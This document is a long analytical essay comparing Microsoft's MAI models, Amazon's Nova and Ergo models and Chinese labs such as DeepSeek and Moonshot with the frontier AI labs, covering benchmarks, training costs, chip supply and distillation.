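Suleyman's public claim was weaker than the one he had made to staff. He wrote that MAI-Base-2 was "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both claims could be true, since Microsoft's private tests presumably used other text, while OpenAI's test uses only code from its own codebase. If OpenAI trains its models on similar internal code, the test may favor those models. But the only published test scores support a claim of rough equality with GPT-5.6, not superiority.

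The scores can at least be compared, which is unusual. Labs split text into tokens in different ways, and longer tokens are harder to predict, which makes a model's loss look worse. Microsoft avoids this problem by using the same tokenizer as OpenAI.

The claim about compute could well be right, but nobody outside the two companies can check it, because that requires knowing how much OpenAI used. Microsoft also trained later, and methods improve across the industry over time. The Information reported in March that OpenAI had finished pretraining Spud, so Microsoft reached a similar point about six months after OpenAI.

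The saving is also small compared with what a frontier lab spends. Microsoft's run used about 14.6 million chip-hours. At a plausible rental price of $4 per chip-hour, that would cost just under $60 million, and a run four times as large would cost about $230 million. Even the larger figure is less than half a percent of OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026. Efficiency matters more because it lets a lab build more with the chips it has, and Microsoft used part of its gain to train a bigger model.

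### What the comparison leaves out

Customers use a model only after post-training, and OpenAI's results show how much that stage can matter. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) points out that log-perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Yet GPT-5.2 could work through long programming tasks that GPT-4 could not do. Nearly all of that progress came from post-training and teaching models to reason before they answer. A lab that matched OpenAI's base model in 2025 might still have been more than two years behind in its products.

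Microsoft's first base model, MAI-Base-1, has a lower loss than GPT-4, so it is probably at least as good as the base model of GPT-5.2. The finished model, MAI-Thinking-1, scored 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro and 97.0% on AIME 2025, while OpenAI had reported 55.6% and 100% for GPT-5.2 six months earlier. The gaps are small, and the two labs may have run the tests differently, but the results suggest that Microsoft got slightly less out of a base model that was just as good.

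GPT-5.6 was also no longer at the frontier by October. OpenAI had introduced it on June 26 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5*). By early September, Claude Fable 5.1 had passed it and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which the company's president called a "generational leap" (International Business Times, 2026, *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model*). Microsoft was therefore comparing an unfinished model with a product's underlying model that was almost four months old and a generation out of date.

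OpenAI's loss figures allow a rough estimate of how far Microsoft still lags in pretraining. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate, MAI-Base-2 is about four and a half months behind OpenAI's model at 0.76. At the old rate, it would be more than two and a half years behind. Microsoft's second base model improved on its first by as much as the gap in loss that remains, so another improvement of that size would close the gap if OpenAI made no further progress.

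### Seven models at Ignite

Microsoft released seven more models at its Ignite conference on November 17 and promoted them mainly on price. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that MAI Code 2 reaches 96% of the performance of Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price, and 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price.

The second comparison is more useful. If both are right, GPT-6.1 Sol costs about an eighth as much as Opus 5.5 and is nearly as good at these tasks. The 5% figure therefore mostly reflects how expensive Opus is, and a customer who wanted to save money could already have gone to OpenAI. MAI Code 2 is still a good deal cheaper than Sol, but its quality may not hold up elsewhere. *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) points to a "cliff" in the model's results on SWE-Atlas, another coding benchmark.

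Microsoft also says that MAI Cyber 2 Flash beats GPT-6 Astra on a cybersecurity benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task. This is plausible for a specialized model, because Microsoft trains it for one kind of work and gives up breadth that the customer doesn't need. Building specialized models is a sensible business for a company with millions of users in GitHub and Excel, but this result is weak evidence of whether Microsoft could build the best general model.

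Independent rankings are much weaker evidence that Microsoft has caught up. Microsoft was not among the top seven companies in Artificial Analysis's September 4 ranking, so any score it had was at least 12 points below GPT-6 Astra's. That ranking came before MAI-Base-2, on which Microsoft plans to build its next generation of models. Outside testers cannot score MAI-Base-2 as a product until Microsoft makes it into a product, and in mid-November the general reasoning model on Microsoft's website was still MAI-Thinking-1.

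### What Microsoft knew about OpenAI

Other late entrants may not be able to match Microsoft's progress in pretraining, because Microsoft started with advantages they lack. It had a legal right to OpenAI's confidential methods, and Suleyman's comparison with Spud shows that it knew things about OpenAI's models that the public did not. Microsoft has not said how much of this knowledge went into the MAI models. Its promise about distillation covers the outputs of other companies' models and doesn't rule out learning from their methods.

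Even limited access could save a lot of money. If a lab knows what loss a rival reached and how much compute it used, it can tell whether its own methods are behind before committing to a large training run. Outsiders had no such figures until OpenAI published its own in November, and those still omit the compute.

The partnership also let Microsoft take its time. It could keep selling OpenAI's models while its own were mediocre, and its stake in OpenAI, worth perhaps more than $100 billion, would pay off even if the in-house effort failed.

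Microsoft had close access to OpenAI for years and still has no general model near the top of the independent rankings. The old contract explains part of the delay, but it ended more than a year ago. Documented methods evidently don't replace a team that has used them at full scale, particularly in post-training. Microsoft is therefore a discouraging example for an entrant that hopes to reach the frontier by licensing another lab's technology, though the first reasoning model built on MAI-Base-2 will show whether this assessment is too harsh.

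## Amazon's in-house Nova models

Like Microsoft, Amazon could sell a leading lab's models while developing its own. But no known contract limited the size of the models Amazon could train, so its record is a fairer test than Microsoft's of what a rich cloud company can do. In 2026 it planned to spend $220 billion on capital projects, more than any other company in the industry. None of its own models has come close to leading an independent ranking of general capability.

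Amazon's early expertise was mostly in voice assistants. After ChatGPT appeared, the company put Rohit Prasad, head scientist of its Alexa assistant, in charge of building a competing language model. Former Alexa executives ran almost the whole effort at first, according to Fortune's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (2025).

### From Titan to Nova 2

Amazon announced Titan, its first language models for business customers, in April 2023 alongside Bedrock, a service through which its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells access to models from many companies. Bedrock also included Anthropic's Claude, so Titan competed with Claude on Amazon's own service from the start. Amazon published no scores at launch that customers could use to compare Titan with GPT-4.

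The Nova family replaced Titan in December 2024, and its largest model, Nova Premier, followed in April 2025. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Langford, Shah et al., 2025) claimed both "frontier intelligence" and industry-leading value for money. The claim to frontier intelligence was hard to defend, because OpenAI had released a reasoning model three months before Nova appeared and Amazon had nothing comparable for another year.

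Most independent scores for the first Nova models date from long after their release. In mid-2026, Design for Online's *Amazon: Nova Pro 1.0* listed Nova Pro at 13.5 points on the Intelligence Index, 260th of 378 models. Few models would compare well after a year and a half, so this result exaggerates how weak Nova Pro was when it was new. But Amazon's flagship also ranked only 79th in LMArena's user votes in late 2025, according to The Verge's column *Amazon’s bet that AI benchmarks don’t matter*. Prasad told the columnist that benchmarks weren't showing the models' real power.

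Nova 2, announced in December 2025, was a large improvement. In Amazon's own tests, the top model, Nova 2 Pro, equaled or beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 10 of 16 benchmarks and Gemini 3 Pro on 8 of 16. These results and the independent scores in the first column below come from *Amazon Steps Forward*, in a newsletter published by Andrew Ng, who sits on Amazon's board. The second column shows scores on a harder version of the same index, which Artificial Analysis introduced about a month later. The Nova scores in that column come from labindex's *Amazon Nova 2*.

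| | Index in December 2025 | Version 4.0, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 32 | 19 |
| Nova 2 Pro, medium reasoning | 62 | 36 |
| Leader | 73 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 51 (GPT-5.2) |
| Nova 2 Pro's gap to the leader | 11 | 15 |

Nova 2 Pro nearly doubled its predecessor's score on both scales, and it might have done better at the high reasoning setting, which Artificial Analysis had not yet tested. The closest Amazon has come to the leader on this index is eleven points, 32 months after it announced Titan. By September 2026, Amazon was not among the index's top seven companies.

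### The people Amazon hired

In June 2024, Amazon hired David Luan and his co-founders from Adept, a startup building models that operate ordinary software by clicking and typing. Most of Adept's staff also joined Amazon, which licensed the startup's technology, reportedly for about $330 million. That was about half of what Microsoft had paid Inflection three months earlier.

Luan ran a new Amazon lab in San Francisco. Its main product was Nova Act, a service for building agents that work in a web browser. Amazon (2025) reported 90% reliability for tasks that early customers had automated with it, so the hiring produced something close to what Adept had set out to build, though not a leading general model. Luan left in early 2026, after less than two years, and several other Adept recruits have also left. Amazon then closed the lab.

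Amazon made a smaller deal with more lasting effects in August 2024, when it hired the founders of Covariant, a robotics startup, including Pieter Abbeel, a well-known reinforcement learning researcher. In December 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, announced that Prasad was leaving. Jassy combined the model teams with custom chips and quantum computing under Peter DeSantis, who had spent 27 years at Amazon and overseen much of its cloud infrastructure. GeekWire reported that Abbeel would lead frontier model research in the new organization.

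Amazon could now design its models and chips together, as Google does. Quantum computing has no obvious connection to language models, so its inclusion suggests that Jassy was also grouping long-term technical projects under an executive he trusted to deliver them.

Amazon gave up on most of the Nova line in July 2026. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Business Insider report that the company was phasing out Premier, the multimodal Omni model, and its image and video generators. Existing customers could keep using these models, but staff described them as in "keep the lights on" mode. Amazon moved the resources to Abbeel's group, which was building a single new model.

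### Ergo

Amazon released its Ergo model on December 1, 2026, and made it open-weight, which no Nova model had been. *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the release came 11 months after Amazon formed the team behind it. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion for each token.

Amazon (2026) says Ergo ranks first among American open-weight models on all seven coding tests it reports. The table compares Ergo with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed model in Amazon's results. It omits GPT-6.2 Astra, which had come out in November, and all Gemini models.

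| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best closed model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public coding test) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| AutomationBench-AA (office workflows) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.4 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Amazon's private software engineering test | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 70.2 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Amazon's private test of very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 (Claude Fable 5.2) |

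Amazon's distance from the frontier ranges from one point to more than 50, depending on the test. Amazon's Ergo beats Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 71.3, on DeepSWE but trails it by 20 points on Amazon's private engineering test. Amazon argues that its private tests are the most objective because it kept their data out of training. If so, Ergo is much further behind the leaders than its results on public coding tests suggest.

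Ergo scored 65.4 on the private tests, between April's GPT-5.5 (55.3) and September's GPT-6 Astra (80.8). By this estimate, Amazon is three to eight months behind on this kind of work.

Comparisons with other open models are less clear. Ergo beats Kimi on all three of Amazon's private tests but loses to it on eight of the nine public ones. Moonshot may have prepared Kimi for the public tests, or the private tests may suit a model that Amazon trained because their tasks come from Amazon's own businesses. Nobody outside Amazon can run the private tests to find out.

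The few independent results so far suggest that Ergo is good at office work. It scored slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra on AutomationBench-AA, a private benchmark run by Artificial Analysis. It ranks much lower in ordinary use. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) puts it fourth among open models and 32nd overall on Agent Arena, an index that draws on millions of user sessions. Kimi beats Ergo on most public tests, which suggests that Ergo would score below Kimi's 46 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index. That would put Amazon more than 15 points behind the leaders of early December.

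### Selling and owning other companies' models

Amazon can also profit from frontier models by investing in the labs that build them and renting those labs computing power. It put $8 billion into Anthropic in 2023 and 2024. In April 2026 it added $5 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial targets. In February 2026 it had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion. At OpenAI's valuation of about $850 billion that spring, the first payment bought a little under 2% of the company.

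Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded a pretax gain of $9.5 billion on its stake in Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025 alone. The gain exceeded all the cash Amazon had invested in Anthropic by then, but it was an increase in the stake's estimated value, not money Amazon had received.

Both labs also agreed to use Trainium, Amazon's counterpart to Google's TPUs. In October 2025 Amazon opened a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic. Some of Amazon's investment therefore returns as cloud revenue, and Amazon gets two demanding customers to test its hardware. Jassy told investors in October that Amazon intends to offer Trainium outside its own cloud by the end of 2027, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026).

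Trainium has been less important to Amazon's own models. Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, reports that Amazon used a mix of chips, including Trainium, for Ergo's post-training. The benefit is clearer when customers run the model. To produce each token, a chip has to read the parameters in use from memory, so memory speed usually limits how fast a model can generate text. Trainium3SR, a new version of the chip, relies on SRAM, a small but very fast memory built into the processor. According to Faisal, Ergo generates more than 400 tokens a second on the ordinary Trainium3 and 2,200 when the new chip is used alongside it.

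Amazon can do without the best model if Jassy is right about the market. He told investors that six to eight frontier models of similar quality would exist within two or three years, and that most companies would use several. A company that sells access to all of them would then have a good business whichever model leads. Amazon continued to offer rivals' models in the week it launched Ergo, announcing that customers could run Claude in their own data centers (Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations expand their* (2026)) and that Bedrock would offer OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber (クラウド Watch's *AWSがAIエージェント基盤を6層で強化へ、OpenAI「GPT-6 Cyber」のBedrock提供も発表* (2026)).

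### Whether Amazon was trying to lead

Amazon's results could mean that it tried to build frontier models and failed, or that it only ever wanted cheap models that were good enough.

Amazon's statements support both the view that it was aiming for the frontier and the view that it was competing on price. It called its model group an artificial general intelligence organization, and Reuters reported in 2023 that the group was training a model with two trillion parameters, which would have been one of the largest anywhere. But Amazon also emphasized price in every Nova launch. It presented even its flagship, Premier, partly as a way to make cheaper models, describing it in a technical report as a "teacher" for distilling smaller Nova models. That approach had some success. About seven months after Premier's release, Amazon reported that Nova 2 Lite, a small model, outperformed Premier on multi-step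 tasks at a seventh of the cost.

The flagship's price is harder to reconcile with a plan to be cheap. Nova 2 Pro cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which scored eight points higher on the Intelligence Index. Early access also required a subscription to another Amazon service at $100,000 a year.

Amazon's own products relied on Claude for difficult work. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Amazon would use Claude in the new version of Alexa because early versions with in-house models sometimes took six or seven seconds to answer. When Alexa+ launched in February 2025, Amazon disputed reports that Claude handled most of the difficult work and said Nova had handled more than 70% of conversations over the previous four weeks. That fits the second explanation, since most requests to a voice assistant are simple. Coding is more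 demanding, and Amazon's programming tool Kiro offered only Claude models when it was introduced in July 2025.

Amazon probably wanted a frontier model, failed to build one and then made low cost its main strategy. If it had always been content with adequate models, it would have had little reason to replace the head of the program, close a lab and drop its flagship within eight months. The Ergo model, at $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, is Amazon's first large model whose price clearly fits a low-cost strategy. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at Forrester, told Herrera that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn’t leapfrog anyone".

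### How little of the budget a model needs

Amazon's $220 billion is a poor measure of its effort to catch up. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results but delivers strong cloud* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that the total includes robots and satellites as well as data centers. Jassy also said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking the capacity almost as fast. At that rate, Amazon needs less than three days to install as many chips as Microsoft used to pretrain MAI-Base-2.

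Pretraining a model takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token of text. If Ergo learned from 30 trillion tokens, as Microsoft's first base model did, it would have needed about 10^25 operations, or roughly eight million hours on an H100 running at a third of its peak speed. At $3 an hour, that would cost around $25 million, about a hundredth of a percent of Amazon's 2026 capital budget. Experiments, staff and post-training might multiply the cost by 50, but the total would still be under 1% of that budget.

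Amazon seems to have spent very little of its huge budget on trying to build a frontier model, so its case can't show that such a budget isn't enough. A cloud company might hold back because it can rent the same chips to customers at a profit. AWS kept about 39% of its third-quarter sales as operating profit, and its customers wanted more chips than it had. Each chip that Abbeel's team uses for an experiment is one that AWS can't rent to Anthropic or OpenAI, both of which Amazon partly owns.

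## Chinese labs that came close with fewer chips

Three Chinese startups, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), have stayed within months of the leading American labs, even though the US government has restricted exports of the best AI chips to China since 2022. They have had to be much more careful with hardware than Amazon, which could pay for a large training run with a tiny part of its budget. They are the best available evidence of how little an entrant needs.

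All three labs started with existing resources or expertise. The hedge fund High-Flyer had already bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips when it founded DeepSeek in 2023. Yang Zhilin, who had done language-model research at Carnegie Mellon and Google, co-founded Moonshot in March 2023, the same month Elon Musk incorporated xAI. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019. The three hired mostly young researchers trained in China instead of bidding for star researchers. In Lambert's July 2026 podcast *Open models recap*, his colleague Florian Brand describes the Chinese research teams they had visited as 200 or 300 people, mostly in their mid-twenties, all working to make one model good.

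### What $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek released its V3 model on December 26, 2024. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training at $5.576 million. Many people took this for the full price of building such a model, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day in late January 2025.

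| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pretraining took 54 days on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips.

The 2.8 million chip-hours reported for V3 are believable. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, required about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. To finish in the reported time, each chip had to run at about a third of its normal peak speed, which is typical of a well-run project. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own formulas to predict a similar 2.5 million hours, and concluded that V3 followed the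 usual relationship between a model's size and its training cost.

The dollar figure is much easier to misread. DeepSeek said that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. The final run needed no restarts, so any failed runs would have happened during that earlier work. The figure also excludes salaries. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the reasoning of one of its own R1-series models, and the table does not include that model's cost.

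The $5.6 million figure assumes that the chips were rented at $2 an hour each. Buying all 2,048 at around $30,000 each would have cost about $60 million, not counting networking or buildings. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek's servers, including many not used for this run, had cost about $1.6 billion. The $5.6 million is therefore roughly what another company would have paid to repeat the run if it already had DeepSeek's code, data and experience. It leaves out the research needed to work out what to run, which cost far more.

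### How DeepSeek saved compute

V3's biggest saving in computation came from its mixture-of-experts layers, the design Microsoft later used for its MAI models. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) puts the computation needed to train it at 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. Meta trained that model on a similar amount of text and reported 30.8 million chip-hours, eleven times DeepSeek's total.

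Like Microsoft later, DeepSeek had to keep the router from overloading a few experts. The usual remedy is to penalize the model for uneven routing during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse at its main task. DeepSeek gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the router chooses. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones.

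DeepSeek also compressed the model's attention memory. A transformer uses all the earlier tokens to produce the next one, and it stores two sets of numbers for each so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This store, the key-value cache, can fill a chip's memory when the text is long. DeepSeek's method keeps one short summary per token in each layer and computes the full numbers from it. V3 needs 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a 100,000-token document, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52, on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The saving mostly helps when the model is generating text, so it explains little of the low pretraining cost. It matters more for serving customers and for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many long answers.

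The third saving came from doing most of V3's calculations with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which halves the memory the numbers take up and lets the chip work up to twice as fast. Rounding errors can build up and spoil the model, so DeepSeek used higher precision for the most sensitive steps. It also scaled small blocks of numbers separately, so that one unusually large value didn't ruin the precision of numbers outside its block. Finally, DeepSeek scheduled data transfers to happen during calculations, which made up for much of the H800's slower connections between chips.

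DeepSeek published all of these methods, so American labs could use them too. Efficiency can make up for a shortage of chips only while the leader is less efficient. Once both sides use the same methods, the lab with more chips can run more experiments and train a larger model.

### DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek previewed V4 on April 24, 2026, sixteen months after V3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a Pro version with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, trained on 33 trillion tokens. The same rule of thumb puts pretraining at about 10^25 operations, three times as many as for V3. That would cost only about $16 million at V3's training speed and rental price.

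V4 combines the cache entries of neighboring tokens, and in some layers each new token attends only to the most relevant combined entries. With a million tokens of context, V4 Pro needs a tenth of the memory of DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2. DeepSeek estimated from reasoning tests that V4 Pro was three to six months behind the leaders. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agents, V4 Pro came close to Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the previous November.

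DeepSeek then put price ahead of size. V4.1 Flash, released on September 10, has 552 billion parameters and uses 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. This suits agents, which read far more than they write. DeepSeek (2026) reported that Flash beat V4 Pro. The company began sending all V4 Pro requests to Flash until V4.1 Pro is ready. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reported that early outside tests showed better performance for the price but no clear lead in capability. Flash costs $0.60 per million output tokens off-peak, while Moonshot charges $10 per million for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

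On July 16, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a very large model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself had published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Brand tried K3 on his own programming work and liked its simple, readable code, but found that OpenAI's coding tool caught unusual cases that K3 had missed. He rated K3 at about the level of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, which were three to four months old.

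Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had already topped a worldwide ranking of coding agents, and GLM-5.3 followed on August 18. The table gives these models' Intelligence Index scores, which can be meaningfully compared only within each row.

| Model | Date of comparison | Score | Leader's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | At least 54 | 60 | 6 at most |
| GLM-5.3 | Early September 2026 | 60 | 66 | 6 |
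| Kimi K3.1 Pro, version 4.3 | October 23, 2026 | 55 | 58 | 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, version 5 | October 27, 2026 | 46 | 58 | 12 |

Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro is K3 with further post-training. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had scored so well against the frontier before. Fifty days after GPT-6 Astra's first results, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Astra's 53 points. The leader, Claude Opus 5.5, was three points ahead.

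Moonshot took 43 months to get within three points of first place on the index. xAI, founded in the same month, led the index after 28 months, but with far more chips. Moonshot held its position for four days, until the index switched to harder and more private tests.

### How many months behind

A fifty-day lag is a best case. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

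A more recent estimate covers open-weight models, the best of which have mostly been Chinese. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that they had trailed closed models by four months on average since January, with a gap of eight points. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and seven points, so the open models had not gained on the closed ones. The frontier usually takes nearly seven months to advance eight points, so four to seven months is probably a fair range for the lag in 2026.

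Some widely quoted figures make the gap look smaller. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models' scores were 6% lower in June, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at about 3% by October. Like a gap in points, a percentage gap depends heavily on how hard the tests are, so it is a poor measure of the lag in months.

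### Six months to the open frontier

Catching up with the best open-weight models is much quicker. In November 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Lambert's observation that many Chinese companies had needed only about six months to reach roughly the level of the best open models. Some had started only after DeepSeek became famous. By October 2026, according to Lambert, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have ranked above the best Western one if Meta and the startup Reflection had not just released theirs.

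The best open models are easier to match than the best closed ones, partly because they are less capable. If the best open model is four months behind the best closed one, a company that matches the open model is still four months behind the closed one. A newcomer can also download the open model, compare it with its own and read how the developer built it. The most valuable knowledge in closed labs comes from unpublished experiments, many of which an entrant has to repeat.

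In Shao's interview *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, Lambert describes the Chinese labs as fast followers. Once they see that something like a reasoning model or a coding agent works, they concentrate on building a good, cheap version. A Moonshot engineer told him that trying to catch up, rather than push the frontier forward, helped keep costs down. A lab that takes the lead loses this saving, because nobody has yet shown which expensive experiments will succeed.

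Quickly matching the best open models is therefore weak evidence that a company can match the best models overall with a few more months of work. It is also less valuable commercially when 20 other companies have done it, because customers can download a competitor's model and run it for little more than the cost of the chips.

### Alibaba and ByteDance

Two of China's richest technology companies have done worse than the startups in general capability. Alibaba, the online retailer and cloud company behind the Qwen models, promised in February 2025 to spend about $53 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. ByteDance, which created TikTok, reportedly planned to spend about $23 billion on capital investments in 2026.

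Moonshot and Zhipu ranked fifth and sixth in Artificial Analysis's list of September 4, 2026. Alibaba and ByteDance were not in the top seven, so their best models scored at most 41 on version 4.3 of the index, at least 12 points below GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek was not on the list either, but it released V4.1 Flash six days later.

Lambert thinks Alibaba's large models have never been as good, relative to their competitors, as its small ones. He compares the company with Google and suspects a lack of focus. Small models that developers can run cheaply bring customers to Alibaba's cloud, so it has a good commercial reason to work on them. Alibaba also lost Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical leader. ByteDance has put much of its effort into video models. It also runs China's most popular chatbot, which takes up chips that a startup could use for research.

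Their results look much like Amazon's and Microsoft's, although it is hard to tell how much either company wanted the best general model. Alibaba owned about 36% of Moonshot in 2024, much as Amazon owns part of Anthropic. Among Chinese companies, at least, a larger budget did not produce a better model.

### Whether chips now hold these labs back

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to the think tank IFP.

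Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that even Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centers, has only about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, and they expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. They measured the cooling equipment at the Inner Mongolia site in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then combined this with Huawei's chip sales to estimate the computing capacity inside.

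By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold a total of 907,000 Ascend 910C chips, each about three quarters as fast as an H100. Together they equal about 690,000 H100s, compared with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 alone. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's output of computing power at about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

Even so, a site like Horinger has far more computing power than a single training run needs. At a third of peak speed, its chips could in principle do the arithmetic for V4 Pro's pretraining in less than five days. The chip shortage is more likely to limit reinforcement learning, service to customers, and the many experiments that come before a run. DeepSeek charges twice as much at peak hours to spread out demand, and users of Kimi K3 ran into constant errors in its first days. But popularity can cause the same problems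 for a lab with plenty of chips, as when Google had to ration Gemini in June.

The main explanation is that Chinese labs use their resources more efficiently. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts also credit efficiency for the labs' progress. Lambert suspects that these labs get more capability out of each dollar, though he isn't sure whether the cause is lower pay, subsidies or better-trained staff. They also have far fewer users than OpenAI or Anthropic, which leaves a larger share of their chips for research.

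Huawei's chips help too, particularly for running finished models. The delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat model entirely on Chinese chips, and Brand considers this very likely. But an earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that domestic chips had never been the main ones used by the leading Chinese developers, and newer evidence suggests the best labs still prefer Nvidia's.

Some of that evidence is in the models themselves. A model's parameters start as random numbers whose values depend partly on the hardware that generates them. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026), Will DePue describes recovering traces of these starting values from published models. Six models released since April 2026, including Kimi K3 and the small version of DeepSeek V4, matched Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips,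 while earlier models from the same companies matched an older generation. The method identifies the chips that generated the starting values, which aren't necessarily the ones used for training, but a lab would have little reason to use different ones.

SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) also reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, about five times the estimated capacity of Horinger's AI buildings. Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia and elsewhere. Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies owned about 5% of the world's AI compute excludes both the restricted chips and the rented ones. The startups did work with fewer chips than their American rivals, but they had more and better chips than the official figures suggest.

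This makes it hard to say how well Chinese labs would do alone. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish capability that rests on Chinese chips, talent and data from capability that depends on American sources, such as smuggled chips and the outputs of American models. Today's lag reflects both. The US government has begun to tighten its controls, and in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that the lag could grow to as much as nine months. If efficiency and Huawei's chips can compensate for the shrinking supply from Nvidia, the lag should stay near its 2026 range of four to seven months.

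## Training on a leader's outputs

Anthropic and OpenAI say that Chinese competitors owe part of their progress to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Labs commonly use distillation to teach smaller, cheaper models from their largest ones, as Amazon did with Nova Premier. It matters to late entrants because it might let them buy, for a few hundred thousand dollars, what a leader took years to learn to produce.

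### How a student model learns from a teacher

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. A developer who has the teacher's parameters can read all of these probabilities and train the student to match them, a method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). At each position in a text, training tries to reduce this loss:

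L = Σ p(v) × ln[p(v) / q(v)]

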